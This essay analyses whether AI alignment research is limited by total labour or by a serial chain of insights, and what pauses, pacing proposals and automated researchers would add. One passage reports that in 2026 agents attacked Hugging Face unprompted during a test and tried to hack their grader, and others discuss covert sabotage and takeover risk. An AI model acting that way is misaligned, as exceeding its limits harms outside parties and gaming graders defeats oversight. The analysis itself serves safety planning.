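The usual model of this kind of research starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is, which is also Christiano's largest uncertainty. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented this model in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, and developed it in a series of posts for the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He had in mind problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, or producing a machine superintelligence, where people may not know even the order of magnitude of the work required.

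Let W be the labour the problem needs, as before, and let E be the labour researchers have supplied so far. Suppose W is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. This range is only an illustration. For any E within it,

chance that E is enough = log₁₀(E/100) / 4

The 4 is the number of orders of magnitude between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance is 0% at 100 researcher-years, 50% at 10,000 and 100% at 1,000,000. Doubling E adds log₁₀(2)/4, or about 7.5 percentage points, anywhere in the range. Christiano's easily obtained extra 10% would add about one percentage point.

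Each additional researcher-year adds less to the chance of success as the total grows. It adds about 1 in 9,000 after the field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work, and about 1 in 900,000 after 100,000. This is why people who measure effort in researcher-years are so keen to add researchers to a small field.

Those chances are calculated before any work has been done. If a field has worked for 1,000 researcher-years without success, W must be more than 1,000, so only three orders of magnitude remain and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success. After 100,000 researcher-years without success, the next doubling has a 30% chance. The chance rises this steeply only because the example assumes that W is at most a million.

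The Global Priorities Project version of the model includes two cases where the logarithm is a poor approximation. In the first, everyone knows that part of the problem is repetitive and takes 1,000 units of effort. Less effort than that has no chance of success, and the chance may rise quickly just above 1,000. In the second, people know a slow method that takes 100,000 units but are unsure whether a quicker one exists, so there is a large probability that the problem will take the full 100,000. Alignment could resemble the first case if every solution needs a lot of routine testing. It is harder to think of a slow method for alignment that everyone agrees would work.

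Cotton-Barratt also applied the logarithmic rule to whole fields, which contain many problems. Researchers tend to solve the easiest and most valuable problems early, so progress rises roughly with the logarithm of resources. A field whose resources grow exponentially then makes steady progress. Nicholas Rescher had reached the same rule in 1978 from the history of science, finding that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples is new drugs in the United States, where approvals rose about linearly while resources grew exponentially, though he noted there may be other causes.

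Cotton-Barratt expected the logarithmic rule to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. Under the square-root relationship, doubling the total gives 41% more first-rate contributors. Alignment is a young field, so hiring might advance it more than the logarithmic rule implies, though Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

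He showed how to turn the rule into an estimate for medicine. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in investment adds about 0.6 months. Alignment researchers cannot yet do this calculation because they have no agreed measure of progress to use in place of life expectancy.

A chain of equally long steps would also produce Rescher's pattern of steady progress from rapidly growing resources. The two explanations differ on what happens when a field stops growing. If returns are logarithmic, progress slows because each doubling of total researcher-years takes longer than the last. If the chain is the limit, progress continues at the same pace as long as the people working on the chain stay.

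### Adding the chain to the model

Cotton-Barratt's model for a single problem has no term for serial time. In the model, 1,000 people working for ten years have the same 50% chance of success as 10,000 people working for one year, because both groups supply 10,000 researcher-years.

We can also require that the slowest chain fit into the time available. Suppose the chain is equally likely to take anything from 0 to 50 years, as in the rough calculation about Soares's argument. The probability that it fits is then 20% for ten years and 40% for twenty. The chance of meeting both requirements depends on whether problems that need more labour also tend to have longer chains. It is the product of the two probabilities if labour and chain length are unrelated, and the smaller of the two probabilities if they always rise together.

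| People and time | Labour only | Labour and chain, unrelated | Labour and chain, rising together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 10 years | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 2,000 people, 10 years | 57.5% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 1,000 people, 20 years | 57.5% | 23% | 40% |

In the labour-only column, doubling the headcount helps as much as doubling the time, but once the chain counts, doubling the time helps far more. When problems that need more labour also have longer chains, the extra thousand people add nothing, because every problem that was short of labour also had a chain longer than ten years. The last two columns give upper limits, since a field may organise the work badly.

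If somebody is 90% sure that the chain fits into ten years, and the two requirements are unrelated, doubling the headcount adds 6.8 percentage points, nearly as much as in the original model. So people who agree about the logarithm can disagree by a factor of more than four about how much doubling the headcount helps, depending on whether they put the chance that the chain fits at 20% or 90%.

Multiplication also helps to explain why MIRI was so much more pessimistic than Christiano. Christiano described a view, which he linked to MIRI, that a good outcome needs many things to go right at once. If the overall chance is close to zero, a sensible improvement to one of them may only raise that chance from 0.01% to 0.02%. On the labour-only model, doubling effort always raises the chance by more than this while E is within the range.

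It is not obvious which existing projects add labour and which advance the chain. One commenter on Soares's post *a note about differential technological development* took him to think that efforts such as transformer circuits, Anthropic's work on what happens inside language models, mostly speed up parallelizable research, but was very unsure whether he believed this.

### What growth does to each measure

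In a growing field, researcher-years accumulate much faster than calendar time. Suppose the headcount doubles every three years and has now reached 300, the round number used earlier. If growth is smooth, the total labour so far is the headcount times the doubling time, divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1,300 researcher-years. Half of that was done in the last three years and a quarter in the three years before. The next three years would add as much labour as the field's whole history to date.

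If the field is 24 years old, someone who left three years ago has missed half of its labour but only an eighth of its time. If each step takes eight years, the chain has advanced by less than half a step since then. Half of the people now in the field have been there for less than three years, even if nobody else has left. That may not matter much for running experiments, but it matters if the next step requires someone who has thought about the problem for a decade.

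On the logarithmic model, every three years adds 7.5 percentage points as long as the doubling continues. If hiring stopped at 300 people, the next three doublings of total labour would take 4.3, 8.7 and about 17 years respectively. People who think labour sets the limit therefore have good reason to worry when growth slows.

The growth cannot go on indefinitely either, because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, no field can take an exponentially growing share of the economy forever. Reaching a million researcher-years would take almost 29 more years of doubling, by which time the field would have about 230,000 people.

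Money may not be the main obstacle to growing the field. In 2018 Christiano thought the share of AI researchers working on safety had perhaps doubled, and that major machine learning conferences had gone from at most one paper aimed explicitly at alignment to a few. He was giving his own money to alignment projects and said it was "pretty hard" to find good ones, although he thought funders, himself included, might be too cautious. He wanted anyone who could do reasonable alignment work to be able to do it easily, including people who disagreed with the existing organisations.

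### Ord on when a year of work is worth most

In the logarithmic model, a researcher-year counts the same whatever its date. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the date can greatly change its value. He was writing about work on any threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, with AI as his main example.

His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find out that another risk was greater, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. All else being equal, a year of work would be worth more the later it was done.

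Ord gave four reasons to start early. One is course setting, because people heading in the wrong direction waste less effort if they find out sooner. Another is self-improvement, such as training, which is worth more to someone with a whole career left to use it. Self-improvement also includes making an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth is another reason. Money invested at a few percent a year can pay for twice as much labour two or three decades later. Ord thought recruitment could do far better, and that one early hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or fall apart. Growth also levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

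Ord was least certain about serial depth. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where the structure of one storey must be finished before the next is started. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, it could be worth starting sooner, because adding more people at the end brings diminishing returns. But he did not know how many years early the work would have to begin, or how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of spending those years on the wrong problem. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

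Ord's diminishing returns could come from crowding as well as from dependence between steps. The business examples show that ordinary projects with known goals rarely need decades of warning, but they are weaker evidence about research where people may still have to find the basic concepts.

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The leading AI researchers among them gave 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He thought work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as usual. He therefore advised favouring recruitment, training and course setting for about a decade, then putting more into direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so even on Ord's schedule the emphasis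 should by now have moved to direct research. The case for this shift is stronger for anyone who expects dangerous systems before 2040.

Growth and serial depth are both reasons to start early, but on different work. Suppose ten people have 20 years before the deadline, and the slowest chain of serial work takes 15. If all ten spend the first ten years recruiting, they may have a thousand colleagues for the second ten, but the chain will finish five years late. If one of them starts on the chain while the other nine recruit, the field loses about a tenth of its recruits and can still finish in time. Insuring against a long chain therefore sacrifices little growth, as long as someone knows where the chain begins, which Ord's point about nearsightedness gives reason to doubt.

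He allowed for some early research, to learn whether a risk is credible, to win academic respectability or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract. A commenter on the Global Priorities Project version of the essay wanted more early research, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, whereas talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Trying something concrete also teaches lessons that years of planning would not, and a movement that saves its effort for later may have disbanded by then.

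Another commenter argued that people who start early do a larger share of the total work. A third replied that early researchers take the easy problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the effects should cancel out unless early work attracts more work. Under the logarithmic model, the reply is correct if the deadline is known, because an extra researcher-year adds one to the final total no matter when someone works it. But if the deadline might be 10 or 50 years away, work done now counts in both cases, and it counts most if the deadline is early and the total is still small. Christiano's remark about AI arriving soon rests on the same reasoning.

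### Published estimates of the effort needed

All of these calculations need an estimate of how much labour alignment requires, but the published estimates mostly measure something else. They include those by Yudkowsky and Soares and a target OpenAI set in 2023, when it formed a "Superalignment" team of dozens of scientists and engineers to solve the problem in four years, with AI systems doing part of the work.

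| Measure | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | OpenAI, 2023 | Four years |
| Calendar time | Yudkowsky, 2013 | Even 80 years might not be enough |
| Researcher-years | Soares, 2022 | 1,000, in a toy example |
| Serial time | Soares, 2022 | 25 years would be quick for three rounds of new concepts |
| Unclear | Yudkowsky, 2023 | At least half of the 60 years that AI had taken |

The only figure in researcher-years is one Soares made up to illustrate a point about serial time. Anyone who thinks labour sets the limit has to convert the other figures to researcher-years, and the result depends almost entirely on how fast the field grows. In the earlier example, a steady 300 people supplied 9,000 researcher-years over thirty years. If the field instead starts at 300 and doubles every three years, it supplies about 1.3 million over the same period, which is more than the top of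 the range in the logarithmic example.

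## What a pause adds in each measure

A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable AI systems while alignment research continues. People might want one whether they think alignment is limited by labour or by the longest chain of insights, because a pause gives researchers more time for both. The amount of labour it adds depends on how many researchers there are, and the number of steps it adds to the chain depends on how long each step takes.

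Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers work through a two-year pause that delays the first dangerous system by the full two years. The field gains two calendar years and 2,000 researcher-years. The pause also leaves time for 12 more steps in the slowest chain of sequential work if each step is a two-month experiment, but only 0.4 of a step if each is a five-year rethinking of the field's basic concepts. Hiring 2,000 more people for one year would add as many researcher-years without delaying the system.

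| | Calendar time | Researcher-years | Two-month steps | Five-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause, 1,000 researchers | 2 years | 2,000 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 extra people for one year | None | 2,000 | None | None |

Two-fifths of a step can still matter if the field would otherwise run out of time just before finishing one. For someone who thinks the chain could take anything from 0 to 50 years, two more years add 4 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, as in the rough calculation about Soares's argument. For someone whose range is 0 to 5 years, and who expects the deadline within three, the same two years add 40 points. Both have a reason to support the pause, but the second should be willing to sacrifice about ten times as much for it.

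### How far a pause moves the deadline

A two-year pause may delay dangerous systems by less than two years. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in an online debate in 2023, pointed out that most proposals at the time would have stopped developers from training stronger models but would not have restricted chip development. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy developers about 1.7 times as much computing after a two-year pause as before it, and they would quickly make up some of the lost time.

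A commenter in another discussion of pausing guessed that better algorithms and better chips matter about equally to AI progress. If so, pausing only algorithmic progress for six months would give researchers six more months with today's models but three fewer months with stronger ones. On the same assumption, the two-year pause would delay the deadline by one year, adding 1,000 researcher-years and enough time for six two-month experiments in sequence.

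Rivals who do not pause also limit how much time a pause adds. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who argued in 2022 for "buying time", guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. If those three stop for two years and everyone else carries on, the deadline moves back by about the length of their lead. Six months would give 1,000 researchers 500 researcher-years, and a tenth of the time needed for a step that takes five years.

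A pause may also slow the research itself. Belrose expected that governments imposing a pause would vet safety research in case it made AI more capable, as drug regulators vet medical research. If approval added a month to every two-month experiment, a team running one experiment at a time would finish eight in two years instead of twelve.

### A year now or a year at the end

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used to encourage nearly every technically minded person they met to work on alignment directly. They later recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on delaying dangerous AI, up from the roughly 20% they thought were already doing so. The work they had in mind was explaining the risks to AI companies, turning theoretical worries into experiments that machine learning researchers would take seriously, and building tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

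Larsen and colleagues most wanted extra time at the end, just before a company deploys a model that would transform the world. In their example, a test reveals that the model is misaligned, and the company slows down and warns the others. They gave six reasons why this time would be especially valuable, and noted that only four of them apply to slowing AI progress now, for example by publishing less.

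| Reason | What it concerns | Applies to a slowdown now? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field gets the extra time | Calendar time and researcher-years | Yes |
| The field is larger by then | Researcher-years | Yes |
| Researchers understand the problem better | Progress per researcher-year | Yes, perhaps less |
| More research can happen in sequence | Steps of the chain | Yes |
| AI assistants can help | Researcher-years, and perhaps time per step | No |
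| Researchers know how the dangerous system will work | Progress per researcher-year | No |

The second reason applies even to a slowdown now, when the field is still small, because an early pause also adds its time at the end of the schedule. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers today, their number doubles every three years, and a pause moves the deadline from ten years away to twelve. Whether the pause happens this year or in year ten, the field gains the work it does in years eleven and twelve. By then it is more than ten times as large, so the gain is about 26,000 researcher-years, not the 2,000 that today's researchers would contribute in two years.

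This works only if people keep joining during an early pause. If people join because the latest models alarm or fascinate them, a pause now would slow recruitment and do more damage than a pause in year ten.

The third reason resembles Ord's point about nearsightedness, that people know more about a danger when it is close. Larsen and colleagues thought this reason might be weaker for a slowdown now, because researchers who leave alignment to work on delay stop adding to what the field knows.

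That loss can be large. In a field of 1,000, raising the share who work on delay from 20% to 50% cuts the number doing alignment research from 800 to 500. If the field doesn't grow and the deadline is ten years away (the middle of the range Larsen and colleagues assumed), the 500 need 16 years to do what the 800 would have done in ten. The people who switched would have to delay dangerous AI by six years to make up for the research they would have done.

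Larsen and colleagues answered that the best researchers should stay. They thought it plausible that each of them is worth more than 50 to 100 median researchers. If one researcher in a hundred is worth 50 median ones and all of these top researchers stay, the delay needed falls from six years to three. If the field also doubles every three years, the delay falls to about one year, because many more people are working during the time gained at the end.

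The test is much easier to pass for the chain of insights, because any delay, even a month, gives the people working on it more time as long as they stay where they are. The advice to move so many people is therefore much better supported if serial time is the bottleneck, though Larsen and colleagues said only that it could be. Soares objects to capabilities research that uses up serial time out of the same concern.

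The last two reasons favour a late pause over an early one. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of alignment research might be worth 5 to 10 times as much with AI assistants as without them. At that rate, 1,000 people working through a year of late pause would do the equivalent of 5,000 to 10,000 of today's researcher-years. How many extra serial steps they could complete depends on whether the assistants make each step faster or only do more work in parallel.

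### Whether researchers can use the time without better models

Belrose thought that extra calendar time does little for alignment if researchers have no better models to study, because nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt. Engineers have to test it, fix the faults they find and test again. A pause in 2023 would have confined alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

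As evidence, Belrose cited what she called the last "pause", the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose wrote that MIRI had since admitted that its efforts in this period failed. In 2016 Stuart Russell began a programme on machines that help people while unsure what those people want, and according to Belrose, researchers widely regarded it as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She expected false but plausible ideas to become orthodoxy in another pause, because nobody would have the evidence to refute them.

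Her claim means that the next step in the chain cannot begin until a stronger model exists. If she is right, a two-year pause that delays both that model and the deadline by two years would add 2,000 researcher-years but no steps.

The years before 2020 are weak evidence for this, because the field then lacked people as well as models. A thousand researchers with GPT-4 would have had far more of both than MIRI did. Those years were also more productive than she suggested. Her leading example of recent progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its output and turned hard-to-control language models into useful assistants. Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind had demonstrated the basic method in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. At least one useful step therefore did not require a general model, although how useful it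 was became clear only with later models.

One commenter replied that MIRI's failure is little evidence about whether current methods will succeed, because both approaches can fail. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, MIRI was never likely to solve it. The commenter also questioned whether human feedback counts as progress on alignment, since it may only teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. If so, the field also completed few steps after 2020, and comparing the two periods provides no evidence about the value of better models.

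Someone in a later discussion defended early pauses by arguing that researchers need a method that still works on systems far stronger than any they have tested, rather than one that depends on having the latest model. A pause gives them more hours to look for such a method. An opponent doubted that anyone could find one without access to the strongest models, which would also do most of the research unless the pause came soon. Mathematical theory might be an exception, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that work takes longest.

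David, who had written his own essay for the 2023 debate, accused Belrose of attacking a proposal nobody had made. David wanted governments to start monitoring computing power immediately and then negotiate a worldwide moratorium on systems that developers could not show to be safe. Belrose replied that the worldwide agreement was very unlikely.

She would have opposed a pause even if everything she says about research were wrong. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1–2%, and the chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%. The possible benefit to alignment research came third in her list of what such a pause would do, behind tyranny and the danger of a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards.

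Three years later, the head of Anthropic took a similar view of 2023 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He took the opposite view of current models, calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

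He had just seen some of what they can do. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face unprompted during a test and tried to hack the program grading them. If researchers can learn from behaviour like this, Belrose's objection is much weaker than it was when GPT-4 was the best model. The objection could become stronger again if a later step needs a kind of system that does not exist yet, such as one its supervisors cannot understand.

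### Whether it is safe to wait for better models

If stronger models make research time more valuable, that may be a reason to save the pause until they arrive. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, listed ways his own view of pausing could be wrong. One was that the world might be able to pause early with little downside. Another was that the world might have to pause early because AI could become dangerous before it speeds up research much, though he thought the evidence mostly ruled this out.

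If an early pause does little harm, the world can pause now and again later instead of choosing between the two. Some critics fear political harm, because people may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. A commenter who dismissed most such worries conceded that this might have happened after a pause in 2023, but thought it unlikely after one in 2026.

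The reply to Kwa gave a best guess that AI would become dangerous before it helped much. It said existing models did not seem able to show otherwise, because even though they were not dangerous, a model able to double the speed of alignment research might be.

Kwa answered that models were getting better at research skills, such as programming and mathematics, faster than they were becoming misaligned or good at covert sabotage. Both misalignment and skill at sabotage would have to increase suddenly for serious danger to arrive by the time AI doubled the speed of research. He admitted that the field had no good tests of alignment, and said he would change his mind if models stopped improving at choosing research questions while their bad behaviour became more frequent or serious.

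He wrote this before the events of 2026, which give some support to each side. Amodei thinks AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors. So AI did become useful for at least some research before it caused a catastrophe, as Kwa expected. But the Hugging Face attack came in the same summer, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over enough computers across the internet to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the period when AI is helpful but not yet very dangerous may be only long enough for three to six consecutive two-month experiments, and anyone waiting for the best moment to pause would have to do so within that period.

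Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, would still choose an international pause in two years over one now. In a comment on a case for pausing, he said a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help significantly with the problems under discussion. He saw some merit in the argument that quibbling over the date may make any pause less likely.

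Dickens (2026) argued in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a pause at human level would be harder to get, partly because human-level AI will be worth so much money. If both pauses last equally long and only alignment research matters, Davidson's factor of ten implies that the early pause is the better aim only if it is more than ten times as likely to happen. That is a demanding condition, though Dickens might reject the factor, and waiting also risks a catastrophe before the later pause begins.

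Catching up makes the comparison worse for an early pause. Suppose a two-year pause now means losing one year with stronger models later, as in the rough estimate about chips and algorithms. If that later year is worth ten of today's, the pause gains two of today's years of research and loses ten. An early pause that doesn't restrict chips could then set alignment research back, even if every country observes the pause. Someone who thinks the chain consists of human insights, which AI assistants barely speed up, would value the two kinds of year about equally and still see a net gain of about one year.

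### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would buy

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed slowing AI progress without halting it. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, firms in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek wider agreement. Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

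The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wanted the time for: more reliable operations at AI companies, alignment, interpretability and testing. Many people can share most of this work, and much of it comes in short cycles. A year or two allows 6 to 12 rounds of two-month experiments, with thousands of researchers and perhaps many AI assistants working in parallel, but less than half of a rethinking that takes five years. Amodei's claim therefore holds only if the remaining chain of sequential steps is short or the steps are quick. His argument that current models are worth studying shows that researchers would have work to do in the extra time, but not that they would finish it.

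The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this kind of assumption in Amodei's follow-up essay of November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Amodei must believe that skilful execution and moderate caution could make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz agreed that careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If the same holds for much stronger systems, alignment is mostly a matter of labour, and one or two years could be plenty.

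The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), contained more definite commitments. It again called a pause or stop infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws to slow the use of AI to improve AI. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

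These rules would gain less time than their names suggest. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a deliberately generous estimate that the 14-day rule would gain 84 days. He assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. But the rule withholds only the newest model, so people and older models can continue the research.

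The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI development to estimate the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that following the 14-day rule throughout would postpone AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60–90-day rule would postpone it by three and a half to five months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. The two waiting-period figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thought the last one slightly too low.

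These delays come to the following amounts for a field of 1,000 people. The last row uses ten years as an example of a much longer slowdown.

| Proposal | Delay | Researcher-years | Two-month steps | Five-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 5–8 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.01 |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 77 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 290–420 | 1.8–2.5 | 0.06–0.08 |
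| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 1,000–2,000 | 6–12 | 0.2–0.4 |
| A slowdown of many years | 10 years | 10,000 | 60 | 2 |

Even the longer waiting period is much shorter than Amodei's extra year, but it is only part of his plan. He suggested that a regulator could lengthen it substantially, and he also wanted to block models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety. Such a block has no fixed length. It lasts until the safety work is good enough, which removes the need to guess the length of the chain beforehand but requires someone who can tell when the work is done. Lifland preferred to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research.

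The 14-day rule may also help alignment by giving safety researchers a small lead, which the table leaves out. According to techtrenches.dev, safety work is exempt, so for two weeks safety researchers can use the newest model while capabilities researchers cannot. The newsletter objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders cannot check the dates.

Lifland wanted many years of slowdown because he did not think researchers were only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work. Amodei had written in the follow-up that the right choices could make the risks very small, and Lifland took him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take far longer than such a slowdown could last. He did not say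 whether the extra years were needed for labour or for insights that must come in order. A ten-year pause would help with either, but if labour were the only shortage, a large hiring programme could replace part of the pause.

Lifland thought a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

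In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, also started from the lead, sorting his plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much lead time would be available. This order makes sense if time is the scarce resource, since a company with three months has to rely on methods that are almost ready. A reader of one of Amodei's essays put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, and thought two or three years spent well on safety would make it substantially lower. Three months is long enough for one and a half two-month experiments and three years for 18, but neither is long enough for a step that takes five years.

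MIRI has called for a much longer halt. Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his estimate of at least thirty years for alignment work explains why he would not settle for one or two. The case for such a long halt is strongest if those are serial years. Supporters of an indefinite halt need not know how long the chain of serial work is, since the halt can last until researchers finish.

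A pause that has to last decades would be hard to keep in force. At the rate Belrose cited, a given sum would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and about 4,000 times as much after thirty, so smaller and smaller groups could afford a forbidden training run. Such a pause would almost certainly have to restrict chips as well as training runs.

Häggström also wanted companies to stop, unilaterally if necessary. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop the car. His argument doesn't depend on any estimate of how much alignment research a halt would allow, because if carrying on is likely to kill everyone, stopping is worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing in the meantime.

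## Automated researchers: more copies or faster steps

Many people in the field put more hope in AI systems that do most of the research than in a pause that would give alignment researchers more time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes a common form of this hope, in which most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time", the last stretch before dangerous systems arrive, so work done now adds little. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that once artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, a laboratory can raise its output by adding computing power. Research gets harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries, but the gain from more computing power may far outweigh that slowdown.

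Running many copies could be enough if alignment progress is limited by the total amount of labour. Ten thousand automated researchers, each as productive as a person, would do more work in one year than 300 people do in thirty (9,000 researcher-years). But if progress depends on a chain of insights, each building on the last, the number of copies matters much less than how quickly each copy can finish a step.

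### A 25-year chain with automated researchers

Both effects are already visible on a small scale. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. A machine learning researcher there said that AI models could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training future models. The researcher would finish a chain of such tasks sooner, even if each task depended on the one before. The employee produced far more than one person could have alone, but the environments didn't depend on one another, so the same tools might not have shortened a chain of dependent tasks at all.

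Suppose a chain takes people 25 years, as in Soares's example. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would also need 25 years, and almost all of the 250,000 researcher-years they could supply in that time would be useless for the chain. A single copy working ten times as fast as a person would finish in two and a half years.

That is only true if every part of the chain speeds up. If 30% of the 25 years goes on experiments or human review that take as long as before, then tenfold speed cuts the other 17.5 years to 1.75, and the total is 9.25 years. Even infinitely fast researchers would need 7.5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

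overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Here f is the share of the time that does not speed up, and k is how much faster the rest becomes. If f is 30% and k is 10, the chain goes 2.7 times as fast. With the same f, raising k can make it at most 3.3 times as fast. The table shows how many years a 25-year chain takes after the speedup.

| Speed of the rest | Nothing stays slow | 10% stays slow | 30% stays slow | 50% stays slow |
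|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 4.75 | 9.25 | 13.75 |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Once researchers are ten times as fast, shrinking the slow part of the work usually saves more time than speeding the researchers up further. In the 30% column, another tenfold speedup saves about a year and a half, while halving the slow share saves more than three years.

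Copies can shorten a chain only when failed attempts take up much of its length. Suppose the 25 years consist of five insights, and each idea researchers test takes a year and has a one in five chance of working. Testing one idea at a time, they need an average of five years per insight. If ten teams test different ideas in parallel, at least one idea works in 89% of years, and the whole chain takes about 5.6 years on average. More teams can't bring it below five years, because each insight still needs a successful year-long test. Better judgement can also shorten the chain, and it needs no extra labour. If researchers learn to pick ideas with a two in five chance of working, a single team finishes in an average of 12.5 years.

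The ten teams only help if they try different things. If they all choose the same idea each year, the laboratory uses ten times the labour and the chain still takes 25 years. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, regards lack of variety as a severe limitation of present systems, because copies of one model share its biases. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects developers to fix the problem eventually, since neural networks are much easier to reshape than human brains.

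### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Most economic models of automated research do not contain a chain. They descend from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation used for headcount here, it is

rate of progress = δ × P^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, P the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that β represents "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents "stepping on toes". Twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

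If λ is one half and we ignore fishing-out, a field with 100 times as many researchers moves only ten times as fast, which is a heavy penalty. But a field with 10,000 times as many moves 100 times as fast, so it makes 25 years of progress in three months. With a million times as many, the same progress takes nine days. For any positive value of λ, however small, enough researchers could finish any project within days.

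With this kind of equation, automation can lead to an explosion. Automated researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more automated researchers, who find better algorithms sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that this feedback could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

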